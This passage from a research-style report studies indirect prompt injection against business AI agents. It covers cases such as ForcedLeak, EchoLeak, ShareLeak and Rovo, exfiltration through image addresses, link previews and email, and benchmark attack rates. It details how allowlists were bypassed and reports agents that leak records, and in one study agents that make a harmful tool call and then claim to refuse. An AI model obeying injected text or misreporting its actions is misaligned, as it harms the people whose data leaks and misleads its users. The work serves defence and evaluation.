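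In a sales setting, the attack might use a connector that offers to standardise company names before each Salesforce search. The HubSpot, Salesforce and Gong connectors would all be genuine, but the agent could pass customer data from any of them to the new one. Approving the connector once would not be enough, because some tools load their descriptions from the developer's server each time they start, so the text could change after approval.

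### Instructions that take effect later

An enquiry stays in HubSpot until someone deletes it. An agent that reads only the current week's leads will soon stop seeing it, but a request to compare all enquiries from one industry could bring it back into the agent's context a year later. By then the agent may have tools and permissions that it lacked when the outsider wrote the text.

Text in a shared context lasts as long as the conversation. In the Tokyo example, the malicious message had no obvious effect until the user asked for a hotel, and then the wrong results came from a different app.

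An instruction saved in an assistant's memory can affect later conversations. Many assistants save facts and preferences about their users, and Microsoft (2026) found companies exploiting this for advertising. The companies' websites had buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company, typically as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. One prompt contained marketing copy for a sales platform. A sales manager who clicked that link and later asked the assistant to compare such platforms might have received a biased answer without knowing why.

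This differs from an injection in a HubSpot record because the user has to click, and the text then arrives as if the user had typed it. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft does not say how many users' memories changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a malicious app's message might also enter ChatGPT's memory and remain there after the user disconnects the app, but they did not test this.

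### Injection outside the laboratory

Microsoft found ordinary businesses trying to influence AI systems. Google's threat intelligence teams searched for such attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2–3 billion web pages a month. They looked for known phrases, had Google's Gemini model classify the matches and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance on how to summarise a page and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and some would have deleted the files on a user's computer. These were crude, and Google saw little sign of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

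Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of one Common Crawl snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in a million. All of these pages were on just 285 hosts. Further cases from two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to about 15,400 instructions, 95% of which came from 54 templates. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose bots and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The template on the most pages is a request for random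 numbers, which might disrupt a program that copies websites but poses no threat to a customer database.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the instructions on their own sites. Contributors to other people's platforms, such as job advertisers, wrote 18%, and commenters wrote less than 2%. A sales agent reads what strangers write into systems its company uses, such as mailboxes and customer databases. A public crawl cannot reach these systems, so the web figures are a poor guide to the agent's risk. Both searches also began with lists of known phrases, so they would have missed instructions with unfamiliar wording.

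The instructions on the web rarely work, at least on an agent that is only summarising pages. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, in 8% of trials. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

The security company Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two fraudulent campaigns. One used a fake documentation page for a programming library, with hidden text that told agents to buy a $3 licence. The other imitated DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that presented the copy as the real site. Zscaler tested the licence page on its own agent, which could browse and make payments, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. The agent paid when running on four of the 26 models tested. The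 fake DeBank site misled two of the 26, but none when the agent also had the real site for comparison.

Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", but they come from its own sandbox, and it documents no agent outside its tests that paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none matched the small sum the page requested, as SC Media also reports. Zscaler thinks the money may have come from earlier attacks. The page also asked human visitors to pay, so even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent paid. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless attributes financial losses to the campaigns.

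Other security companies have reported injected text on live websites, including Unit 42 in *Fooling AI Agents* and Forcepoint, whose report appeared in the same week as Google's and is covered in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Finding the text on a website shows an attempted attack, but confirming a loss would also require evidence from the victim, such as a log showing that an agent read the page and then made the payment.

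## How data gets out and records get changed

After an agent follows an outsider's instruction and fetches private data, the data still has to reach the outsider. An agent with an email tool can send it, but agents without one have leaked data by displaying a picture. Other attacks don't need to get data out, because they do their damage by changing the company's own records.

### Kinds of exit

The most direct way to get data out is to have the agent send it to an address the attacker controls, which is how PromptArmor's Agent Builder workflow leaked Salesforce records. Letting an agent write only to colleagues would block that route, but a message can also contain images that the recipient's software loads from the internet. In a test summarised by daily.dev, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, sent a Teams or Outlook message whose image addresses contained download links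 for company files. Loading the images sent those links to an attacker's server. The attack worked in all five trials, and the agent never asked for approval.

Images can leak data because a web address can carry text. The browser sends the server whatever follows the site's name, and the server's owner can read it in a log. An agent that can open web pages can therefore leak data by opening an address with the data added at the end. An agent without that tool may still be able to put an image in its answer, with the data added to the image's address. The chat window requests the image as soon as it displays the answer, which sends the data to the server even if the image doesn't exist.

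A link in the agent's answer can carry data out in the same way when the user clicks it. Messaging services often fetch links to show previews, so the data can leave without a click as soon as the agent posts the link. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Copilot Studio agents in Microsoft Teams and some bots in Slack among the combinations of agent and app that leaked data in tests.

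The agent can also write the data into a record that the outsider can read. Cato Networks, a security company, demonstrated this against the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. As Willison recounts in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, an outsider submits a support ticket containing an instruction. When an employee uses an AI tool on the ticket, the tool acts with the employee's permissions and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. In the running example, a landing page published through HubSpot would work the same way.

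### Damage inside the records

Cato's support ticket could also make the agent alter internal records, which requires only permission to write.

Suppose the sales manager's agent can update Salesforce, and an attacker's enquiry leads it to change the bank details on a partner's account. The finance team later pays a commission to the attacker, and the change appears in Salesforce under the manager's name. Or the agent adds a note that the manager promised a prospect a discount, and a colleague honours it. False entries like these are probably harder to deal with than deleted opportunities, because nobody knows to look for them. Someone is likely to notice that an opportunity is missing, and the company may have a backup.

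A changed record can also leak data later. If the agent replaces a customer's email address with the attacker's, the next salesperson who emails that customer a quote sends it to the attacker. Limits on where the agent may send data would not prevent this, because a person sends the email.

Salesforce's *Security Advisories* list two changes from August 2025 that address this kind of harm. Salesforce first made its Agentforce agents ask for confirmation before updating a customer's contact details. Eleven days later it extended the requirement to other actions, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and commenting on a support case. It gave prompt injection as the reason and called both changes proactive, without mentioning any attack. The changes cover only Agentforce's standard actions, and Salesforce recommends that customers add the same confirmation to sensitive actions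 they have built themselves. The person confirming still has to notice that something is wrong, and an incorrect account number is easy to miss.

### ForcedLeak

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, discovered the ForcedLeak attack on Agentforce in July 2025. Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*, describes each step.

The researchers switched on Web-to-Lead, Salesforce's web form for new leads. The form's name, company and email fields held at most 80 characters each, but the description field held 42,000, so they put their instruction there. Agentforce had already answered a general-knowledge question from them, which they took as a sign that the agent would follow requests outside its job.

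In Noma's test, nothing happened until an employee asked Agentforce to check the lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent then read the description, looked up the email addresses of the company's leads and added an image to its answer, with those email addresses in the image's URL.

Noma plausibly describes the employee's query as a standard business request. The query also suited the attack unusually well, because the injected text was written as questions and the employee had told the agent to answer them. Noma doesn't report how often the attack succeeded or whether it would have worked with a plainer request, such as one for a summary.

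Salesforce's content security policy, which lists the domains a browser may load images and other material from, should have blocked the image. But the registration had expired on one listed domain that looked like Salesforce's own. Noma bought the domain for $5 and set up a server to record incoming requests. When the answer appeared, the browser requested the image from that domain, and the request delivered the email addresses to Noma.

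Noma reported its findings to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged them three days later. Salesforce recovered the expired domain and, from 8 September, enforced an allowlist of web addresses for its agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce said the allowlist would prevent an injected prompt from generating or calling a malicious link. Noma published its findings on 25 September. It gave the attack a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 but described only potential damage.

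The outsider's text and the stolen data were both in Salesforce, so ForcedLeak was not a full cross-application attack. But the image address it used to send data out would work equally well in one. If the agent had also been able to read HubSpot, the address could have carried HubSpot records, and the browser could not have distinguished them from Salesforce records.

### EchoLeak and ReLeak

EchoLeak crossed between applications, though all of them belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching the user's email, files and other material and adding the relevant passages to its context. Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider's email could make Copilot leak data from any of these sources.

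*EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the attack, reports that the attacker needed only a single email and no login. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, and Copilot's answer got past a filter meant to remove outside links. The data left as part of an image address. Zenity, another security company, notes that the user's software requested the image automatically, through a Microsoft domain that Copilot's content security policy trusted.

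Security researchers call such attacks "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open the email or click anything. Somebody still has to use Copilot, since it retrieves the email only when the email seems relevant to a question. An attacker can make retrieval more likely by writing about a topic employees often ask about.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft listed it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

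The same team, by then part of Cato Networks, found three more ways to get data out of Copilot the following year. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents all three, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* also describes them. One relied on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetching an image address. Another relied on Microsoft's background systems opening addresses inside documents that Copilot generated. The third used the supposedly isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft fixed all three between September and November 2026, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

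The attacks still began with an email, and Microsoft's protection against injected instructions failed again. The 2025 fix had blocked one way to get data out of the product, but there turned out to be at least three others. In two of those three, Microsoft's own systems made the outgoing request, so controls on the employee's browser would not have stopped it.

### From an email to Salesforce

A 2025 test by Zenity comes closer to the running example because it involved two vendors. Zenity built a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, and gave it access to a mailbox and to Salesforce. An outsider's email started the agent, which followed the instructions in the email, looked up Salesforce records and returned them by email. No employee had to do anything. Zenity ran the attack on its own agent, so no real customer lost data, and Microsoft later said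 the technique no longer worked.

The agent's job was to answer emails, so it could send data out in a reply without using a hidden image. Blocking outside addresses would have made it useless for customer service because it couldn't have emailed customers. A better restriction would be to let the agent send a customer only that customer's own records.

### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

In April 2026, the start-up Capsule Security published two attacks in which the instruction came through a public form. At the same time, the company launched a product for controlling agents and announced $7 million in funding, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026).

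ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio agents that process forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists. Text in a form made the agent collect SharePoint data and email it to the attacker. According to an article reposted on longform.social, Capsule found that the agent sent the data even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious. Microsoft rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers in January 2026. Microsoft assessed that the attack required no user action and that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026).

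Claw Times claims that Microsoft's fix did not fully stop the leak, but neither Microsoft nor the reposted article supports this. The claim may come from Capsule's remark about flagged behaviour, which could refer to the version before the fix.

PipeLeak used the same Salesforce web form as ForcedLeak. An employee asked an Agentforce agent to review a lead, and the agent emailed customer data to the attacker. Salesforce's allowlist of web addresses was already in force, but it covers links and images, not email. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that its agents would by default ask a person to confirm before sending email.

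The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) states that attackers exploited both flaws in practice. This claim goes beyond Capsule's findings, which came from its own demonstrations, and contradicts Microsoft's assessment of ShareLeak.

### Atlassian Rovo

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test on Rovo, Atlassian's agent. A user uploaded a file containing a hidden instruction and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, then opened a URL on the attacker's site that included the contents of tickets and documents. It did not ask for approval, and the chat showed only the suggested ticket changes. PromptArmor also calls this attack zero-click, although the user had to upload the file.

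PromptArmor adds that the instruction could instead come from support tickets or connected applications, and that Rovo could leak anything it can reach through its connectors. Either change could let the attack cross between vendors.

The attack worked even after an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but did not remove its tool for opening search results. An administrator who used the setting could reasonably have believed that it stopped data from getting out this way.

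PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number two days later, but did not answer two further messages, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published on 5 August. The Hacker News (2026) reports that customers had no patch to install and could only limit which applications and groups used Rovo. On 8 July, Atlassian had fixed a separate Rovo flaw, found by the security company Varonis, in which clicking a link loaded the attacker's instruction straight into the chat.

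### Are there real victims?

| Case | Entry | Data | Exit | What a user had to do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce web form | Salesforce leads | Image address | Ask about the lead | Recovered the domain, enforced an allowlist |
| EchoLeak | Email | Microsoft 365 email and files | Image address | Ask a question that brought up the email | Fixed |
| Zenity's Copilot Studio test | Email | Salesforce records | Email | Nothing | Said the technique no longer worked |
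| ShareLeak | SharePoint form | SharePoint data | Email | Nothing | Fixed |
| PipeLeak | Salesforce web form | Salesforce records | Email | Ask for a review of the lead | Fixed the scenario, added confirmation |
| Rovo | Uploaded file | Jira and Confluence | Opening a web address | Upload the file and make a request | No fix by 5 August 2026 |

No discoverer or vendor has identified a real victim in any of these cases. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak or ShareLeak. For the others, the published evidence comes from researchers attacking systems they had set up themselves.

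This is only weak evidence that no attacks took place, because a company that lost data in one might never have found out. In Rovo's case the chat looked normal afterwards, and in ForcedLeak the only outgoing traffic was a request for an image from a domain that Salesforce trusted.

Noma, Aim, Zenity, Capsule, PromptArmor and Varonis all sell security products or services, so they benefit when such flaws look common and serious. The affected software vendors' fixes are good evidence that most of the flaws were real. The security companies' claims about severity are less certain, and the companies seldom report how many of their attempts failed.

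### What destination allowlists can stop

A destination allowlist names the sites that an agent may contact or link to and blocks all others. In September 2025, Salesforce began requiring an administrator to approve each outside domain that an Agentforce agent uses, as TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that Salesforce replaces every unapproved address in Agentforce's chat window with a placeholder before the answer appears. The browser therefore never requests an image from that address, and the user has no link to click. A fake login screen also fails, because it would have to load material from the attacker's site.

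This defence does not depend on the model, so the image won't load even if the injected text has completely misled the agent.

Salesforce's list covers only addresses in the agent's answers, and PromptArmor points out that the agent's tools need other safeguards. The list also protects only Salesforce's own products. The sales manager's agent runs outside Salesforce and shows its answers in a different window, so the maker of that software would need to restrict what the window loads.

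Allowlists fail when a trusted site can pass data to an outsider. The email application Superhuman allowed images from the Google domain that hosts shared documents. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in a web request. Willison recounts in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that one malicious email made Superhuman's assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the problem.

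Willison (2026) describes a similar test by PromptArmor on Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The agent was allowed to contact Anthropic's service, and the injected text made it upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. In both cases the data went to a reputable company, but the allowlist did not distinguish between that company's customers.

A trusted site can also forward a request to an attacker. In SearchLeak, which Varonis published in 2026, a victim clicked a link that contained an instruction for Copilot. Copilot's policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker, according to a press report reposted on SoylentNews. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it, according to a Varonis article for the Cloud Security Alliance. ReLeak used Bing in a similar way some months later.

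Administrators can weaken a list of approved sites without realising it. An approved domain may expire, as in ForcedLeak, and an entry in Salesforce's list applies throughout the organisation, not just to agents. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses a Google domain as its example of a site to approve, and data left through that same domain in the Superhuman case. Approving the domain would not necessarily let data out, because administrators set separately whether images may load from a site. PromptArmor recommends blocking images wherever the agent does not need them and not approving sites that host content from the public.

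The enforcement can also have gaps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that Zenity got company names and deal sizes past Salesforce's list in 2026 by using DNS, the system computers use to look up a site before contacting it. The attack, SalesBleed, began with the same web form as ForcedLeak and PipeLeak. Zenity reported it in June, and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August.

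Salesforce also offers data masking, which replaces sensitive values with placeholders before the model receives them, so the model has less to leak. The ready-made patterns cover data such as names, email addresses and bank account numbers, but not deal sizes. To hide deal sizes, a company would have to mask that field, which would make the agent less useful to a sales manager.

A list that limited the manager's agent to Salesforce, HubSpot and Gong would block the forwarding that Kolhe imagined. The agent could still publish opportunities on a HubSpot landing page, because the list has to include HubSpot for the agent to do its job.

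## How often models obey injected text, and what training and filters change

The attacks on Agentforce, Copilot and Rovo show that injection works on real products, but not how often. To measure the frequency, researchers run many prepared attacks on a model and count the share that succeed, called the attack success rate. Published rates for recent models range from 0% to more than 96%. These rates depend on both the model and the test, and the differences between tests are often large enough to hide the differences between models.

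### AgentRedBench

In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) attacked eight models in 215 scenarios covering 24 business applications, including Salesforce, HubSpot and Gong. Both work for StackOne, which sells integrations that connect agents to such applications.

Each scenario consists of a harmless request from a user, a type of attack and a test for success, such as whether the agent emailed a certain address. Claude Haiku 4.5 acts as the attacker and writes the injected text. The test software places this text in a record, such as a customer note or a calendar invitation, inside a simulated application with the same tools as the real one. The model under test then works on the user's request and comes across the text when it reads the record. A judge, also Haiku 4.5, reads the log of the run and decides whether the attack worked fully, partly or not at all. If it failed, the attacker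 receives the judge's comments and writes a new version, up to five attempts in all. The attacker can't change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the tools, so it has roughly the access of someone filling in a web form.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to add third-quarter progress to the Salesforce note on a customer, ACME, and to email a summary to the account owner. An attacker has added a line below the note's ordinary progress entries. The line looks like an administrative record and gives an outside address as the new destination for the account's summaries. The agent reads the note and uses Gmail to send the summary to that address.

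This is a cross-application injection because text from Salesforce changed an action in Gmail. In Kolhe's example the agent takes on a new task, but here the user already wanted a summary emailed to somebody and didn't give an address. Dingeto and Leeney call such gaps "underspecified authorization", and concentrated on them because recent models are reasonably good at resisting open commands to ignore earlier instructions. Some of their attacks change the recipient of a message, some change its wording, and others put the attacker's link into the agent's answer.

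With no defence, the attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.1% of scenarios and on Gemini 3 Flash in 81.4%. They worked on each of the other six models in at least 63.7% of scenarios. Of the successful attacks, 64.8% worked on the first attempt, without revision.

Two further types of attack, in which the user had set an explicit limit, succeeded only 0–2% of the time on every model. For example, the user asks the agent to update only the description of a support ticket, and the injected text contains an instruction to also lower the ticket's priority. This suggests that a precise limit in the request is a simple and effective protection, but the user has to foresee what an attacker might ask for. A sales manager who wants notes on new enquiries is unlikely to add that the agent should leave Salesforce opportunities alone. The number of trials behind the 0–2% figure is also unclear, because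 the other three types of attack already account for all 215 scenarios.

Dingeto and Leeney built a separate set of 50 scenarios in which the agent reads the injected text in one application and the attacker wants it to make a change in another. On Haiku 4.5, 34 of the 50 attacks (68.0%) worked within three attempts. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%. They tested no other model on this set, and their account of it is inconsistent, because in one appendix they describe 49 such scenarios and leave the experiments to a later version. Still, the result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' tests of tool chains, which also suggest that crossing from one application to another is not a major obstacle for attackers.

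### Scenarios chosen because they worked

Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Haiku 4.5 during development. They acknowledge that the resulting rates are upper bounds and regard how the models rank as the real finding.

The selection also affects the models' ranking, at least for Haiku. Attacks chosen because they worked on Haiku are bound to make it look vulnerable, and it scored 79.5%. The researchers attribute the 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet mainly to safety training, but part of it must come from the selection. Sonnet's lead over the OpenAI and Google models is harder to dismiss, because none of the three was used to select the attacks.

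Haiku's score also shows how much results vary between runs. Every scenario in the set had previously worked on Haiku, but about a fifth failed in five new attempts.

The counting rules matter less. The researchers counted Sonnet as resisting in 14 scenarios where the attacker never produced a usable attack. Leaving these out would raise Sonnet's rate to about 34%. They also had GPT-5.4 rejudge 178 of the attempts, and it agreed with Haiku on whether there was any harm in 92.1% of them. Where the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 mostly found harm that Haiku had missed, so the choice of judge probably didn't inflate the rates.

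There is too little data to use the results for individual applications. On the six OpenAI and Google models, 50% to 100% of the Salesforce attacks worked, compared with 22% to 56% of the HubSpot attacks. But there were only four Salesforce scenarios, so a single scenario changes the rate by 25 percentage points. The per-application rates for Gemini 3 Flash are also too low to be consistent with its overall rate of 81.4%, perhaps because they predate a re-run of 75 attacks that had failed for technical reasons.

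Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the researchers published their software but keep the scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them. They do run other people's systems against the scenarios on request.

### Customer records in DecodingTrust-Agent

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, simulated more than 50 applications, including Salesforce and Gmail, and grouped their tests into 14 domains, one of which is customer relationship management. In one example, an attacker sends a fake email thread in which the user seems to have approved a request for data. The agent reads the thread, fetches confidential records from Salesforce and emails them to the attacker.

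An automated attacker developed each attack over up to ten rounds against an agent running GPT-5.1. The researchers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks unchanged on other agents. A program, rather than a language model, judged each result by checking the simulated applications, for instance to see whether the data had reached the attacker's account. When the researchers directly asked agents to pursue the same malicious goals, almost all of them refused.

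| Agent software and model | Customer-records attacks that worked | Ordinary customer-records tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 69.9% | 86.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 66.4% | 72.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 78.8% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 75.2% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.4% | 83.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.6% | 82.4% |
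| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 32.4% | 75.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 9.3% | 4.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest attack success rate, but it completed only 4.2% of its ordinary tasks. The attacks take several steps, and the model was probably too weak to finish most of them, so its low rate is weak evidence that it resists injected text.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks work. Attacks on GPT-5.2 worked 66.4% of the time in OpenAI's software and 50.9% in OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the design of the software and suggest that isolating trusted input or checking consequences before a call would help. The two packages differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature caused the gap.

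An attacker who can only fill in a HubSpot form would probably succeed less often than the table suggests. The attacks in the table include text in tool descriptions and in skills (stored instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs), and an outsider can't write to either through a web form. Across all domains, text in tool descriptions worked on Gemini 3 Pro 63.4% of the time, while text placed only in an application's content worked 26.7% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 31.4% and 19.7%. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-5.5.

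Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software also tended to carry out the harmful tool call and then refuse in their final answer. A user who read only that answer would conclude that the agent had resisted.

### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives the developer's test results for the model, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. The attacks' success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the same 3.77% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 0.05% for attacks in which the user types the malicious text. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore much worse at resisting malicious text that arrived through tools.

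The attacker in these tests is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to write injections. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections and continued the method with Astra. Part of the improvement may therefore come from Astra's familiarity with one attacker's style. OpenAI has retired an older test of injection through connectors because recent models resist nearly all of its attacks.

Tests by outsiders avoid some of this problem. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer,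 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its headline from another result in the same card: no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That is impressive, but even if the trials were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The result also covers only browser use, so it may not hold for an agent working in a customer database.

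The success rate of injections can depend heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, resisted all 200 attempts in a programming environment, VentureBeat reports. When it operated a computer through the screen, the first attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Anthropic reports injection results separately for each setting, which is more useful than one average. A company connecting an agent to Salesforce, HubSpot and Gong would need results for that combination.

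### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The same model can fail at very different rates in different tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 32.1% of AgentRedBench's scenarios. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested it as an email assistant. It failed in 0.67% of cases when the emails did not change and in 96.7% when the attacker could revise them.

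| Test | Source of the attacks | Attempts behind the rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRedBench | Haiku 4.5, revising after each failure | Up to 5 | 32.1% to 81.4% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, customer records | Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.1 | 1 replay | 9.3% to 69.9% |
| OpenAI's own test | GPT-Red | Average over single attempts | 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
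| Email assistant, revised emails | Sonnet 4.6, revising after each failure | Up to 45 | 96.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The tests also define success differently. AgentRedBench counts partial successes, whereas DecodingTrust-Agent requires the attacker to achieve the whole goal. The email test counted any email the user had not authorised, even a polite acknowledgement. Comparisons within one row of the table are sounder than comparisons across rows, because the models in a row faced the same kind of test. The table does not show that GPT-6 Astra is safer than Claude Opus 5, or that it is 150 times as safe as Sonnet 4.6.

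### Repeated attempts

A low rate for one attempt can still mean a high risk from someone who keeps trying. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Both numbers are realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% rate for one of Anthropic's own tests against an adaptive attacker, and calls it a "meaningful risk". An attacker could make 100 attempts because submitting an enquiry form takes almost no effort, although somebody might notice 100 strange enquiries.

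By the same formula, an attacker needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once at p = 1%, and 347 at p = 0.2%. Having to make about five times as many attempts may deter someone who types each enquiry by hand, but not someone who has automated the job.

The formula can be far off because real attempts are not independent. In tests that VentureBeat describes, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a programming environment worked 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for a hundred.

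The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios and a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average. If every scenario has a 1% chance of being breached on each attempt, about 63 will have been breached after 100 attempts on each. If one scenario is always breached and the other 99 never are, the average for a single attempt is still 1%, but only one scenario is breached however many attempts the attacker makes. Most tests lie between these cases. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, rises more and more slowly as p, the chance of success per attempt, grows. Applying the formula to the average p therefore gives a result at least as high as applying it to each scenario and averaging the results.

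An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to work. In 96 of Dingeto and Leeney's scenarios, with Haiku 4.5 as the target, a single attempt succeeded in 55.2%. Repeating the same text up to three times raised the figure to 68.8%, and revising it after each failure instead raised it to 77.1%. The gain from repetition is fairly clear, but the further 8.3 points from revision are less certain because the confidence interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 21.

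For an administrator, an attack success rate measured over many attempts is better evidence than one calculated from the single-attempt rate. If a developer publishes only the single-attempt rate, the formula gives a rough idea of how high the rate over many attempts could be.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can lower p through training, for example by teaching the model to rank instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues published this method in 2024 as the Instruction Hierarchy. As Dingeto and Leeney summarise it, the developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from tools last. A model trained this way should treat a command in a HubSpot enquiry as part of the enquiry and carry on with the manager's request.

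OpenAI trains a model called GPT-Red to write injections that get past other models, then trains the new model to resist those injections while still finishing the legitimate task. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers can't use it. The falling rates from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra are good evidence that this kind of training helps, at least against attacks like those used in training.

Ranking works best when the injected text is clearly a command and conflicts with the user's request. The attacker's line in the ACME note did not conflict with the request. The user wanted the summary sent to the account owner, the agent had to look up where to send it in Salesforce, and the line looked like the answer. An agent that ignored everything in the note except its progress entries would be safe here but would also miss genuine changes that colleagues had recorded.

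Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether training against injection improves a model's judgement in such cases. They produced 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ only in one clause, which either claims that the recipient's assistant already has permission to reply or merely mentions that an automated reply would be fine. Sometimes the user had asked the assistant to deal with the correspondence, so it was right to reply, and sometimes the user had asked only for a summary, so it should have sent nothing.

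Researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of it with extra training against injection. When the user wanted only a summary, Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. Neither model sent anything in response to an older collection of about 4,300 human-written injections. But when the researchers asked the models to report suspicious emails, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

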